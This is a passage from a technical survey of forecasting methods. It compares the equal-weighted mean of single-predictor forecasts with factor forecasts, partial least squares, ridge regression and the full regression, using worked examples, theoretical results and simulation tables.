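If the regressions include the target's past values, the autoregression's forecast replaces $\bar y$, and each predictor contributes only the part of its movement that the target's past does not explain. The factor $1/N$ still applies only to the predictors, so the combination does not shrink the autoregression.

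Han, He and colleagues (2018), in *What Firm Characteristics Drive US Stock Returns?*, derive the same identity for regressions across all US stocks in a single month on one firm characteristic, such as size. Following Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), they read it as two changes to the full regression. First, the combination replaces the full regression's slopes with own slopes. This removes the imprecision of estimating the separate effects of correlated predictors, but it can introduce bias from the omitted predictors. Second, the combination shrinks the whole forecast towards the average.

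Any fixed weights that add up to one give the same formula with $w_i$ in place of $1/N$. The median does not, because a different forecast can be in the middle on each date.

### Where the slopes come from

With standardised predictors and one factor, the factor forecast is

$$\hat y^{\,fac}_{T+h} = \bar y + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat\gamma\hat\lambda_i\,x_{iT}.$$

This resembles the combination, with $\hat\gamma\hat\lambda_i$ in place of predictor $i$'s own slope. The loading $\hat\lambda_i$ depends on how closely predictor $i$ moves with the other predictors, not on the target. The target affects the forecast only through $\hat\gamma$, which scales the whole index. Two predictors with the same loading therefore get the same slope, even if one forecasts the target well and the other is useless. Lee's *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors* explains this in terms of probability models, noting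 that the factors come from a model of the predictors alone, not from a joint model of the predictors and the target.

The mean combination is *supervised*, meaning it uses the target to determine how much each predictor counts. But it ignores how the predictors move together, because it estimates each predictor's slope separately.

Huang and Lee show that the mean combination can be seen as a factor forecast. If a forecaster extracts principal components from the $N$ single-predictor forecasts instead of from the predictors, each component is a weighted average of forecasts. Keeping one component and fixing all its loadings at one gives the mean combination. If the forecaster keeps all $N$ components, it makes no difference whether they came from the forecasts or from the predictors. The two approaches give different answers only when the forecaster drops some components, and then it matters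 whether the target influenced which ones were kept.

### The link to partial least squares

*Partial least squares* is a supervised alternative to principal components that chemists use a lot. The first step of the method, in the version that *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares* (2024) sets out, is almost the mean combination:

1. Regress the target on each predictor separately and keep the own slopes $\hat\beta_i$.
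2. Add up the predictors, each multiplied by its own slope, to get an index $z_t = \sum_i \hat\beta_i x_{it}$.
3. Regress the target on $z_t$ and a constant, and forecast from that regression.

Further steps apply the same procedure to what the first index leaves unexplained.

*The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010) uses the more common definition, in which the first component is the weighted sum of the predictors with the largest squared covariance with the target. The squared weights must add up to a fixed number, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger covariance. The best weights are then proportional to each predictor's covariance with the target. A predictor's own slope is that covariance divided by the predictor's variance, so the two definitions give the same index if the predictors are standardised to have a variance of one.

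So with standardised predictors, and no past values of the target in the regressions, the mean combination and the first partial-least-squares component point in exactly the same direction. The only difference is the scale. The combination multiplies $z_t$ by $1/N$, whatever the data look like, while partial least squares estimates the multiplier:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i\hat\beta_i^2}{\text{var}(z_t)}.$$

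The combination's fixed scale of $1/N$ is never too large for the data used to estimate the slopes. The variance of $z_t$ is largest when all the predictors are perfectly correlated, and even then it cannot exceed $N\sum_i\hat\beta_i^2$. So $\hat\theta$ is at least $1/N$, and equals it only when all the predictors are copies or mirror images of one another. On new data the best scale is usually somewhat lower than $\hat\theta$ because the own slopes are estimated with error, so $1/N$ may be closer to the best scale than it is in sample.

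Han and colleagues checked the scale of the forecasts by regressing actual monthly returns across US stocks on them for 1990 to 2017. A slope of one means the forecasts differ from stock to stock by the right amount. The slope was well below one for forecasts from a regression on all 94 firm characteristics at once, so those forecasts were too spread out. It was above one for the combination forecasts, which suggests they were not spread out enough, although the difference from one was not statistically significant.

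### Two examples with two predictors

The examples below assume unlimited data, so the forecaster knows every slope exactly and the only losses come from the way each method uses the predictors. There are two predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.2. The *predictable variance* is the variance of the part of the target that the true slopes would predict. If a method's slopes differ from the true ones by $d_1$ and $d_2$, it adds

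$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2(0.2)\,d_1d_2$$

to the MSFE.

**(a) Only the first predictor matters.** The true slopes are 0.5 and 0, so the predictable variance is 0.25. The own slopes are 0.5 for $x_1$ and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for $x_2$, which has a nonzero slope because it is correlated with $x_1$. Halving both gives the combination $0.25x_1 + 0.05x_2$. Its slope errors of 0.25 and −0.05 add 0.06 to the MSFE, or 24% of the predictable variance.

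The first principal component of two positively correlated predictors is proportional to their sum, so the one-factor forecast gives them equal slopes. Regressing the target on $x_1+x_2$ gives a slope of $0.6/2.4 = 0.25$, so the forecast is $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2$. It loses 0.10, or 40%.

**(b) Both predictors matter equally.** The true slopes are 0.5 and 0.5, and the predictable variance is 0.6. Each predictor's own slope is $0.5 + 0.2\times0.5 = 0.6$, so the combination is $0.3x_1+0.3x_2$, which loses 0.096, or 16% of the predictable variance. The one-factor forecast is $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which is exactly right.

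| True slopes | Method | Forecast | Predictable variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | Mean combination | $0.25x_1+0.05x_2$ | 24% |
| | One factor | $0.25x_1+0.25x_2$ | 40% |
| | First partial-least-squares component | $0.46x_1+0.09x_2$ | 3% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Mean combination | $0.30x_1+0.30x_2$ | 16% |
| | One factor | $0.50x_1+0.50x_2$ | 0% |
| | First partial-least-squares component | $0.50x_1+0.50x_2$ | 0% |

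The partial-least-squares rows use the same index as the combination but with the best scale. Nearly all of the combination's loss in (a), and all of it in (b), therefore comes from its scale. The one-factor forecast's loss in (a) comes from its direction, so rescaling cannot reduce it.

Huang and Lee's algebra for two predictors gives the combination's loss for any slopes and any correlation $\rho$. With equal weights it is

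$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{4}\left(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2-2\rho\beta_1\beta_2\right),$$

which goes to zero as the correlation approaches one. At a correlation of 0.8, the combination loses 9% in case (a) and 1% in case (b).

### How much of each slope survives

With more than two predictors it helps to see what the combination does to the true slopes. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, study forecasts that average every possible regression with $k$ of the $N$ predictors, and the mean combination is the case $k=1$. In large samples, with three standardised predictors, its slope on the first is

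$$\frac13\left(\beta_1 + \rho_{12}\beta_2+\rho_{13}\beta_3\right),$$

where $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{13}$ are the correlations of $x_1$ with the other two. Dividing by three shrinks the slope. The other terms are the effects of the omitted predictors. In most of econometrics they would count as a bias to get rid of, but here, if the predictors are positively correlated and their slopes have the same sign, they offset some of the shrinkage.

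If the predictors are uncorrelated, every own slope is correct, but the combination shrinks it to $1/N$ of its size and nothing offsets the shrinkage. This loses $(1-1/N)^2$ of the predictable variance, which is why the combination of ten uncorrelated predictors in the earlier example, where only one was useful, got 19% of the possible improvement. With 131 uncorrelated predictors it would get 1.5%, even if all of them were useful. Elliott and colleagues show that averaging regressions with $k$ predictors keeps $k/N$ of each slope, so using three out of 12 predictors at a time keeps a quarter of each slope, compared with a twelfth with one at a time.

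The average forecast has about the right scale when the predictors are near-duplicates. If ten predictors are almost the same series, each predictor's own slope already measures nearly the whole effect of that series, so the average of the ten forecasts is close to any one of them. Dividing by ten is correct because the index includes the same information ten times.

Most sets of predictors are somewhere in between. Suppose every pair of predictors has the same correlation $\rho$ and every predictor has the same true slope. The combination then keeps a fraction $\rho + (1-\rho)/N$ of each slope:

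| Correlation between predictors | $N=2$ | $N=10$ | $N=131$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

The loss is the square of the missing fraction. At a correlation of 0.2, the loss rises from 16% with two predictors to 63% with 131. The one-factor forecast has no loss in every row of the table except the top one, where there is no common factor.

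These numbers follow a general rule. Let $R$ be the correlation matrix of the predictors and $\beta$ the vector of true slopes. The own slopes are $R\beta$, so the combination's slopes are $R\beta/N$. Multiplying by $R$ scales the part of $\beta$ along principal component $j$ by that component's eigenvalue $\ell_j$, so the combination keeps a fraction $\ell_j/N$ of that part. The eigenvalues of $N$ standardised predictors add up to $N$, so this fraction is component $j$'s share of the predictors' total variance. A factor forecast with $r$ factors keeps all of the first $r$ parts and none of the others.

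In case (a), for example, the two components account for 60% and 40% of the variance. The true forecast $0.5x_1$ equals $0.25(x_1+x_2) + 0.25(x_1-x_2)$. The combination keeps 60% of the first part and 40% of the second, while the one-factor forecast keeps all of the first part and none of the second.

The rule also gives the relationship between the two methods when the factor model is true. Suppose one factor drives both the target and many predictors. As the number of predictors $N$ grows, their series-specific parts average out, and the mean combination converges to the factor forecast multiplied by the share of the predictors' variance that the factor explains. If that share is 30%, the combination forecast is 30% of the size of the factor forecast and loses $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the predictable variance.

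Lee argues that equal weights are hard to justify when $N$ is very large, because $1/N$ becomes tiny and a good forecast has little influence on the result. This is right when the good forecasts are few or unrelated to one another, but it does not hold in general. In the one-factor case, each weight goes to zero but the combination's response to the factor does not.

Neither method does well when the target depends on the gap between two similar series. Suppose it depends on a long-term interest rate minus a short-term one, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.9. The gap accounts for only 5% of their total variance, so the combination shrinks both slopes to 5% of their true values and loses 90% of the predictable variance. The one-factor forecast uses the sum of the two rates and loses all of it. Partial least squares recovers the full predictable variance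 in this example. More generally, *On estimating covariances between many assets with histories of highly variable length* (2007) notes that the advantage of partial least squares over principal components can be large when a minor component of the predictors is closely related to the target.

A forecaster who suspects that the gap matters can add it as a third predictor, which cuts the combination's loss from 90% to 40%. The one-factor forecast's loss stays at 100% because the sum of the two rates is still the largest component, but adding a second factor would fix this.

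### Adding duplicates

The choice of predictors is partly arbitrary. A forecaster who includes total employment could also include employment in each industry, so a data set could easily have ten employment series and one interest rate. This imbalance affects the results of both methods, even though copies of a series contain no new information.

The table extends the two examples above by adding eight exact copies of one predictor, for a total of ten series. It shows the share of the predictable variance that each method loses.

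| True slopes | Method | Original two | With eight copies of $x_1$ | With eight copies of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | Mean combination | 24% | 1% | 78% |
| | One factor | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Mean combination | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| | One factor | 0% | 38% | 38% |

In the combination, each copy of a predictor adds the same forecast again. With nine copies of $x_1$, one of $x_2$, and true slopes of 0.5 on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the combined forecast is $0.54x_1+0.06x_2$. The coefficient on $x_1$ is slightly too high, and the coefficient on $x_2$ is close to zero.

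Adding the copies makes the first principal component nearly $x_1$ alone, so the factor forecast becomes $0.61x_1+0.02x_2$. The one-factor forecast is more sensitive to copies than the combination. It does best when the forecaster duplicates the useful predictor and worst when the forecaster duplicates the useless one.

Adding a second factor removes the problem, because two components of these ten series contain everything in $x_1$ and $x_2$. With the mean combination, a forecaster can change only the weights, for example by averaging the forecasts within each group of similar series and then averaging the group averages.

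### Adding irrelevant series

An irrelevant series, one unrelated to the target and to the other predictors, has an own slope of zero, so its single-predictor forecast is the target's average. Including it pulls the combination towards that average. Adding eight such series to the two predictors in case (b) cuts the combination's slopes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.06, because the combination now divides by ten instead of two, and raises its loss from 16% to 77%. The direction of the index does not change, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ still have equal slopes and the other eight series have none.

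What happens to the factor forecast depends on whether the irrelevant series move together. If they are unrelated to one another, the first principal component is still $x_1+x_2$, with an eigenvalue of 1.2 against 1 for each of the irrelevant series and 0.8 for $x_1-x_2$, and the one-factor forecast loses nothing. (This margin is thin. In a sample of 360 months, chance correlations among eight unrelated series can produce a component of about the same size, so a real forecaster might not find the right one.)

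If instead every pair of the eight irrelevant series has a correlation of 0.5, their common movement has an eigenvalue of 4.5 and becomes the first principal component. The one-factor forecast is then the target's average, and it loses all of the predictable variance. The combination still loses 77%, because its loss depends on the number of irrelevant series and not on how they are correlated. Adding a second factor again recovers all of the predictable variance.

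Both methods therefore gain from dropping irrelevant series first. In this example, removing all eight would bring the combination's loss back to 16% and the one-factor forecast's to zero. Huang and Lee note that in 2008 Bai and Ng proposed selecting the predictors that are informative about the target before extracting factors. But the forecaster has to pick the series using the same limited data, and with many candidates some useless ones will look good by chance.

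## What theory says about when combination wins

The two-predictor examples assumed unlimited data, so a method lost accuracy only through wrong slopes. With limited data, the estimated slopes are also noisy, and a method with slightly wrong slopes can forecast better than one whose slopes are right on average but imprecise. Huang and Lee work out how this trade-off determines whether the mean combination or the full regression forecasts better.

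### Two predictors and limited data

Take a target that depends on two predictors,

$$y_{t+1} = \beta_1x_{1t}+\beta_2x_{2t}+u_{t+1},$$

where the predictors have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, and $u$ is unpredictable with variance $\sigma^2$. The full regression contains exactly the right predictors. Its MSFE exceeds $\sigma^2$ only because it has to estimate two slopes, which costs about $2\sigma^2/T$.

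The mean combination has two sources of extra error.

1. Its slopes are wrong even with unlimited data. The loss from this is $L = \frac{1-\rho^2}{4}(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2-2\rho\beta_1\beta_2)$, as in the earlier examples.
2. Its slopes are noisy. Each single-predictor regression estimates one slope, at a cost of about $\sigma^2/T$. The estimation errors of the two forecasts are only partly related, so averaging cuts the cost to about $\frac{1+\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$.

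The combination has the lower MSFE when $2\sigma^2/T$ is larger than the sum of these two, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T} > \frac{2L}{3-\rho^2}.$$

With weights $w$ and $1-w$ instead of equal weights, Huang and Lee's inequality is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T} > \frac{(1-\rho^2)\left[w^2\beta_2^2+(1-w)^2\beta_1^2-2w(1-w)\rho\beta_1\beta_2\right]}{1+2w(1-w)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

(They print $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$ in the denominator. It should be the square, because the two slope errors have correlation $\rho$ and so do the two predictors they multiply.)

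The left side goes to zero as $T$ grows, and the right side does not depend on $T$. So when the full regression is the true model, the combination can win only in a limited sample, and more noise helps it do so.

The table applies the inequality with equal weights and both slopes equal to 0.5. The $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the true slopes would explain.

| Correlation | Combination wins if $\sigma$ is above ($T=100$) | Same threshold as a maximum $R^2$ ($T=100$) | Maximum $R^2$ with $T=360$ |
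|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 18% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 54% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 81% | 55% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the inequality as printed gives 0.90 and 52%, so the correction hardly matters.

Correlation between the predictors makes a big difference because it reduces the combination's loss. At a correlation of 0.8, the combination's slopes are 0.45, close to the true value of 0.5. The full regression's loss from estimation error stays at $2\sigma^2/T$. Its individual slopes become less precise, but their errors tend to have opposite signs, so they offset each other when the predictors move together.

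The gains from combination are small with two predictors. At $T=100$, estimation error adds only 2% of $\sigma^2$ to the full regression's MSFE, and the combination can lower the MSFE by at most about 1.5%. The potential gains are much larger with many predictors. Suppose there are 131 predictors with equal slopes and pairwise correlations of 0.2, and 360 months of data. The combination loses 63% of the predictable variance, but estimation error puts the full regression's MSFE 57% above $\sigma^2$. The combination therefore has the lower MSFE unless the predictors explain more than about 48% of the target's variance.

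### When a relevant variable is missing

Forecasters rarely have every relevant predictor. Huang and Lee therefore add a third variable to the true model, leave it out of both methods, and conclude that the combination can then outperform the other method even with unlimited data.

That conclusion is wrong. Both methods' forecasts are linear functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and with unlimited data the full regression converges to the best such function, whether or not a third variable is missing. Huang and Lee's condition for the combination to win in the limit can therefore never hold.

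They support the claim with a simulation in which the combination still had a very slightly lower MSFE with 1,000 observations (a ratio of 0.9995). The true slopes are 0.3 on both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.6 on the missing variable. The two included predictors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and −0.7 with the missing variable, so when they are high, the missing variable is usually low and cancels most of their effect. The full regression's slopes therefore converge to only 0.0375 each, and the combination's to 0.03.

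With $\sigma = 0.25$, this difference in slopes adds 0.09% to the combination's MSFE at any sample size. At 1,000 observations, estimation error adds about 0.20% to the full regression's MSFE and 0.07% to the combination's, so the combination has a slightly lower MSFE overall. The full regression has the lower MSFE beyond about 1,500 observations, or about 8,400 if $\sigma = 1$.

So a missing variable can help the combination in realistic samples, but only by making the included predictors weak. It can also hurt the combination. If the correlations with the missing variable are +0.7 instead of −0.7, the full regression's slopes converge to 0.56 and the combination's to 0.45. With $\sigma=0.25$, the combination's MSFE is then 20% higher than the full regression's, even with unlimited data.

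### When factor forecasts are efficient

Huang and Lee's inequality compares the combination with the full regression, not with the factor forecast. With dozens of predictors, the full regression is easy to beat. A factor forecast estimates only a few slopes in the regression for the target, so it avoids most of the estimation error that gives the combination its advantage over the full regression.

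The main theoretical argument for factor forecasts is Stock and Watson's proof that, as $N$ and $T$ both grow, they converge to the ideal forecast, the one from the true factors and coefficients. $N$ can grow faster or slower than $T$, but the proof needs these conditions:

- The factors are *pervasive*: each one accounts for a share of the predictors' average variance that does not shrink to zero as the forecaster adds more predictors.
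- The predictor-specific movements are at most weakly related across predictors and over time.
- The factors have stable variances and no trends.
- The target depends on the predictors only through the factors. A few other variables, such as the target's own past, can enter the forecasting regression directly.

Under these conditions, no forecast from the same data can beat the factor forecast in the limit. The mean combination does worse because it shrinks the factor's effect no matter how much data there is.

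The last condition is the easiest to doubt. Building permits, for example, probably help predict housing starts in a way that has little to do with the business cycle. A forecast from a few economy-wide factors would miss most of that, and the theorem does not establish how that forecast would compare with other methods. The mean combination would use the permits series, but with a weight of only $1/N$.

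### When the factors are weak

The pervasiveness condition can also fail. Adding fifty more price series to a data set, for example, may add very little information about the business cycle. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, study this case by letting the sum of squared loadings grow in proportion to $N^{a}$ instead of $N$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, where $a = 1$ means the factors are pervasive. With 131 predictors, $N^{a}$ is about 39 for $a=0.75$ and 11 for $a=0.5$, so the data set is roughly as informative about the factors as if only 39 or 11 of its series responded to them.

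With weaker loadings, the factor forecast still converges to the ideal forecast, but more slowly, and only if the loadings are not too weak. When $N$ and $T$ grow at the same rate, $a$ must be above 1/3. When $T$ grows only as fast as $\sqrt N$, Boot and Keijsers' proof requires $a$ above 2/3. These limits are looser if the predictor-specific movements are independent over time, but such movements are usually not independent in economic data.

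Boot and Keijsers compare the factor forecast with two alternatives that use all the predictors. *Ridge regression* is a full regression with a penalty on large slopes. A *random projection* forecast comes from regressing the target on a few randomly weighted sums of the predictors and averaging the results over many random draws. Both shrink the principal components gradually, whereas a factor forecast keeps the first few in full and drops the rest. If component $j$ accounts for a share $s_j$ of the predictors' variance, ridge regression keeps a fraction

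$$\frac{k s_j}{1+k s_j}$$

of the target's dependence on it, where a smaller $k$ means a heavier penalty. When $k$ is very small this is close to $k s_j$. The mean combination keeps $s_j$, so ridge regression with a very heavy penalty is the mean combination multiplied by a constant. To converge to the ideal forecast, ridge regression needs $k$ to grow with the sample. The mean combination has nothing that plays this role, which is another way to see why its losses persist.

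Ridge regression and random projections converge under the same conditions on the loadings as the factor forecast. They also converge at the same speed when the factors are pervasive, but can converge more slowly when the loadings are weaker, especially when there are many more predictors than periods. The theory therefore implies that factor forecasts should improve relative to the other two as $T/N$ falls.

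In Boot and Keijsers' simulations with two factors and equal $N$ and $T$, the factor forecast was the most accurate method at every loading strength when the predictor-specific movements were independent over time. When those movements had an autocorrelation of 0.7, the factor forecast became noticeably less accurate in small samples with weak loadings, while the accuracy of the other two methods hardly changed. In a short sample, persistent noise can produce a principal component as large as a weak factor's. Principal components may then keep the noise and drop the factor, while ridge regression keeps part of both.

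They also ran a backtest on the 127 US series in FRED-MD, a widely used monthly database. The data start in 1959, and the evaluation period is 1980 to 2023. Every forecast included the target's own recent values, and they chose the number of factors and the size of the penalty using past forecast errors. With a rolling window slightly longer than the number of predictors ($T = \frac76 N$), the factor forecast had a lower MSFE than the alternatives for only about 10% of the series. With a window a third as long as the number of predictors, about 43 months, that share rose to nearly 40%.

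A second test used ten years of data for 102 series at both monthly and quarterly frequency, so $T$ was 120 or 40. The factor forecast beat ridge regression for 12.7% of the series with monthly data and 19.6% with quarterly data. It beat random projections for 5.9% and 18.6%, respectively.

The direction of these results fits the theory, but factor forecasts lost for most series at every window length. Convergence speeds alone cannot establish which method is better at a given sample size, and the simulations suggest that weak factors and persistent noise partly explain the losses. Boot and Keijsers provide evidence that gradual shrinkage often beats keeping a few factors in full, but they did not test the mean combination, so their results don't show whether its heavy shrinkage would also work.

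### Averaging a small model with a large one

How much to shrink depends on how predictable the target is. Clark and McCracken (2008) show this in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* for two forecasts, one from a small model such as an autoregression and one from a larger model that adds $k$ predictors. They assume that the larger model is true but its extra predictors are weak.

Let $P$ be the variance that the extra predictors explain and $c = k\sigma^2/T$ the cost of estimating their coefficients. The small model loses $P$ and the large one loses $c$. These two errors are unrelated, so a forecast that puts weight $a$ on the small model and $1-a$ on the large one loses

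$$a^2P+(1-a)^2c.$$

The best weight is

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1+S}, \qquad S = \frac{P}{c} = \frac{T}{k}\cdot\frac{P}{\sigma^2},$$

and the loss is then $Pc/(P+c)$, which is lower than either model's. When $S = 1$ the two models are equally accurate, equal weights are best, and the average loses half as much as either model.

Standard large-sample theory misses this trade-off because, with fixed coefficients, $S$ grows without limit and the best weight on the small model goes to zero. Clark and McCracken instead let the extra coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, which keeps $S$ constant. This assumption is a mathematical device for preserving the trade-off as the sample grows, not a claim that real coefficients shrink as data accumulate.

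For one-step forecasts with a constant error variance, the natural estimate of $S$ is the F-statistic for the hypothesis that the extra coefficients are all zero. An F-statistic of 4 gives the small model a weight of 1/5. But F tends to overestimate $S$ by about one, so Clark and McCracken also try subtracting one from it, with a floor at zero, which raises the weight to 1/4.

The best weight on the small model falls as data accumulate. If $S=1$ after 80 quarters, the weight is 0.5 at that point, 0.4 after 120 quarters and 0.33 after 160. One simulation was modelled on US inflation, with $S$ starting at 1 and a larger model that added five factors to an autoregression. Over the first 20 quarters, a simple average of the two models' one-quarter-ahead forecasts had an MSFE 2.6% lower than the autoregression's. The best possible weights did no better, and estimated weights lowered the MSFE by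 only 1.8%.

### The mean combination against a correct factor forecast

Clark and McCracken average two forecasts, but their algebra also covers the equal-weighted average of many single-predictor forecasts when one pervasive factor drives the predictors and the target. With many predictors, this combination is a weighted average of the historical mean (the small model) and the factor forecast (the large model), with weights $1-s$ and $s$, where $s$ is the factor's share of the predictors' variance.

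The best weights depend on how well the factor predicts the target, but the combination's weights depend on how closely the predictors move together, so the two match only by chance.

The next table shows how far each method's MSFE exceeds $\sigma^2$, as a percentage of $\sigma^2$, when $s = 0.3$ and there are 360 months of data. The combination's figure is $0.49P + 0.09c$.

| True $R^2$ | Historical mean | Mean combination | One-factor forecast |
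|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2% | 2.04 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 11.11 | 5.47 | 0.28 |

The combination beats both of the others only when the true $R^2$ is between about 0.05% and 0.5%, and then by at most 0.12% of $\sigma^2$. When the target is fairly predictable, the combination does much worse than the factor forecast. At an $R^2$ of 10%, for example, its MSFE is about 5% higher.

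This comparison favors the factor forecast because it assumes the forecaster knows that one factor is enough. Each unnecessary factor adds another 0.28%. Against a forecast that uses five factors when only one matters, the combination wins up to an $R^2$ of about 2.7%. Shorter samples also help the combination. With 120 months instead of 360, the $R^2$ up to which it wins in the one-factor case rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

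The combination could also win if the target depended on components that the factor forecast leaves out, but only in an extreme case. Suppose the first component accounts for 30% of the predictors' variance and the second for 10%, and the forecaster uses one factor. The combination loses 49% of what the first component predicts and recovers only 19% of what the second predicts. Ignoring estimation error, it wins only if the second component predicts at least 2.6 times as much of the target's variance as the first. A forecaster who suspected this could add a second factor.

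### Structural breaks

All of these results assume that the relationships in past data continue to hold. A *structural break*, a lasting change in an average or a relationship, can make the forecast that was best in the past a poor one in the future. Hendry and Clements (2004) argued that averaging forecasts can beat even the best individual forecast when the models are wrong in different ways and the averages of economic series shift.

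Suppose a shift leaves two forecasts with biases of $+2$ and $-1$. Their average has a bias of $+0.5$, smaller in size than either. In general, the average of two forecasts is less biased than the better one whenever the biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the size of the smaller. If both are biased in the same direction, the average is less biased than the worse forecast but more biased than the better one.

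The argument has limits for forecasts from many predictors. As Huang and Lee point out, Hendry and Clements compared the combination with the best individual forecast, not with a model that pools all the information. Also, every single-predictor regression is centred on the target's past average. If that average shifts for reasons that the predictors do not reflect, all the forecasts share a bias that averaging cannot remove. The full regression and the factor forecast have the same problem.

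Breaks in single predictors threaten both methods less. If a statistical agency redefines one series and it jumps, the full regression's forecast moves by the jump times that series' slope. The combination and the factor forecast each give the series only about $1/N$ of the weight in the index. Stock and Watson also prove that their efficiency result holds when the loadings drift, if the drift is small and mostly unrelated across predictors. The proof does not cover many loadings shifting together, and it assumes that the target's coefficients on the factors stay fixed.

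The combination's real advantage over the factor forecast comes when those coefficients change, because it relies less on the factor. Assume, as before, that the factor accounts for 30% of the predictors' variance and that there is no estimation error. If the factor's link with the target holds, the combination loses 49% of the predictable variance $P$ and the factor forecast loses nothing. If the link disappears, the combination adds $0.09P$ to the MSFE and the factor forecast adds $P$. The combination is therefore better on average if the chance that the link has disappeared is above 35%. If the risk is instead that the coefficient has kept its size but changed sign, the threshold is 17.5%.

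### Conditions that favour each method

The table lists the method that theory favours under each condition. The thresholds come from the examples above and would change with other correlations and sample sizes.

| Condition | Method favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few predictors, long sample, predictable target | Full regression | Its estimation cost is small and its slopes are right |
| Many predictors relative to the sample | Combination or factors over the full regression | The full regression's estimation cost grows quickly with $N/T$ |
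| Highly correlated predictors with similar slopes | Combination or factors over the full regression | Both have nearly the right slopes at a lower estimation cost |
| Pervasive factors drive a fairly predictable target | Factors | The forecast approaches the ideal one, while the combination shrinks too much |
| Target almost unpredictable ($R^2$ below about 0.5% with 360 months) | Combination, narrowly | Heavy shrinkage saves more than it loses |
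| Forecaster uses more factors than the target needs | Combination, if the target is hard to predict | Each extra factor adds estimation error |
| Weak factors, persistent noise, small sample | Ridge regression or random projections over factors | Principal components may drop the factor and keep the noise |
| Relevant variable missing | Neither as such | It helps the combination only if it makes the included predictors weak |
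| Factor's link with the target may have disappeared or reversed | Combination over factors | It relies less on the link |
| Target's own average has shifted | Neither | Every forecast has the same bias |

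## Simulations with a known true model

Simulations can check these thresholds because the researcher chooses the true model and therefore knows the best possible forecast. Huang and Lee used simulations to compare the mean combination with the full regression. They drew two predictors with variance one and set the target equal to half the sum of the two plus random noise. They estimated both methods on a window of 100 or 1,000 observations, then rolled the window forward through 100 one-step forecasts. They repeated this 1,000 times with the short window and 100 times with the long one. They used seven standard deviations for the noise, doubling from 0.25 to 16.

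### Two predictors

The table shows the MSFE of the mean combination divided by that of the full regression, for the window of 100. The $R^2$ columns give the share of the target's variance that the true slopes explain, as implied by the design.

| Noise | $R^2$, uncorrelated predictors | MSFE ratio | $R^2$, correlation 0.8 | MSFE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 2.96 | 94% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.48 | 78% | 1.02 |
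| 1 | 33% | 1.11 | 47% | 0.997 |
| 2 | 11% | 1.01 | 18% | 0.991 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.992 | 5% | 0.988 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.985 | 0.4% | 0.988 |

The combination starts to perform better at about the noise levels the threshold inequality implies, 2.9 for uncorrelated predictors and 0.87 for predictors with a correlation of 0.8.

The combination never lowered the MSFE by as much as 2%, but it nearly tripled the MSFE when the signal was strong and the predictors were unrelated. The gain is limited because estimating two slopes adds little error, as the last section explained. The loss occurs because the combination's slopes are half the size they should be. At a noise level of 0.25, this adds 0.125 to an MSFE that would otherwise be about 0.0625. With a longer window of 1,000 observations, the worst ratio was still 2.95, and the largest gain shrank to under 0.2%.

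Few economic targets have an $R^2$ near 90%, so the top row matters less than it seems. The small gains also depend on the simulation design. In a supplement, Huang and Lee cut the window to 20 observations for the correlated predictors. The combination then lowered the MSFE by 3% at a noise level of 0.5 and by about 7% at noise levels of 2 and above.

The combination can beat the full regression and still forecast worse than a method that ignores both predictors. At a noise level of 16 with uncorrelated predictors, the formulas in the last section give an MSFE of about 261.1 for the full regression and 257.4 for the combination. Always forecasting zero, the target's true mean, gives 256.5. The simulations do not include this benchmark.

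Huang and Lee also estimated weights by regressing the target on the two forecasts over the second half of each window. With uncorrelated predictors and noise of 0.25, unrestricted weights cut the ratio from 2.96 to 1.18. Each forecast captures a separate part of the target, so the best weights are about one each, and equal weights of a half lose half the signal. Requiring the estimated weights to sum to one raised the ratio to 3.01. At a noise level of 16, unrestricted weights did worse than equal weights (1.006 against 0.985), and shrinking them about four-fifths of the way to equality gave 0.983.

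### When a predictor is missing

In another set of simulations, the target also depends on a third variable that both methods leave out. The combination had its largest advantage when the missing variable had a large slope and a correlation of −0.7 with each included predictor, the case examined in the last section. The advantage was about 8% with a window of 20 observations, 1.2% to 1.4% with a window of 100 regardless of the noise level, and 0.02% to 0.17% with a window of 1,000.

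Small changes to this design removed the advantage when the noise was low. All the figures below are for a window of 100.

| Missing variable | Ratio at noise 0.25 | Ratio at noise 1 | Ratio at noise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation −0.7, slope 0.6 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Correlation −0.7, slope 0.2 | 1.066 | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| Correlation −0.7, slope 0.6, included slopes of 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 each | 1.098 | 1.006 | 0.988 |
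| Correlation +0.7, slope 0.6 | 1.193 | 1.023 | 0.989 |

The last column hardly varies. Once the noise is large enough, the missing variable makes almost no difference, and the combination forecasts better only because it has less estimation error.

### Averaging with eight predictors

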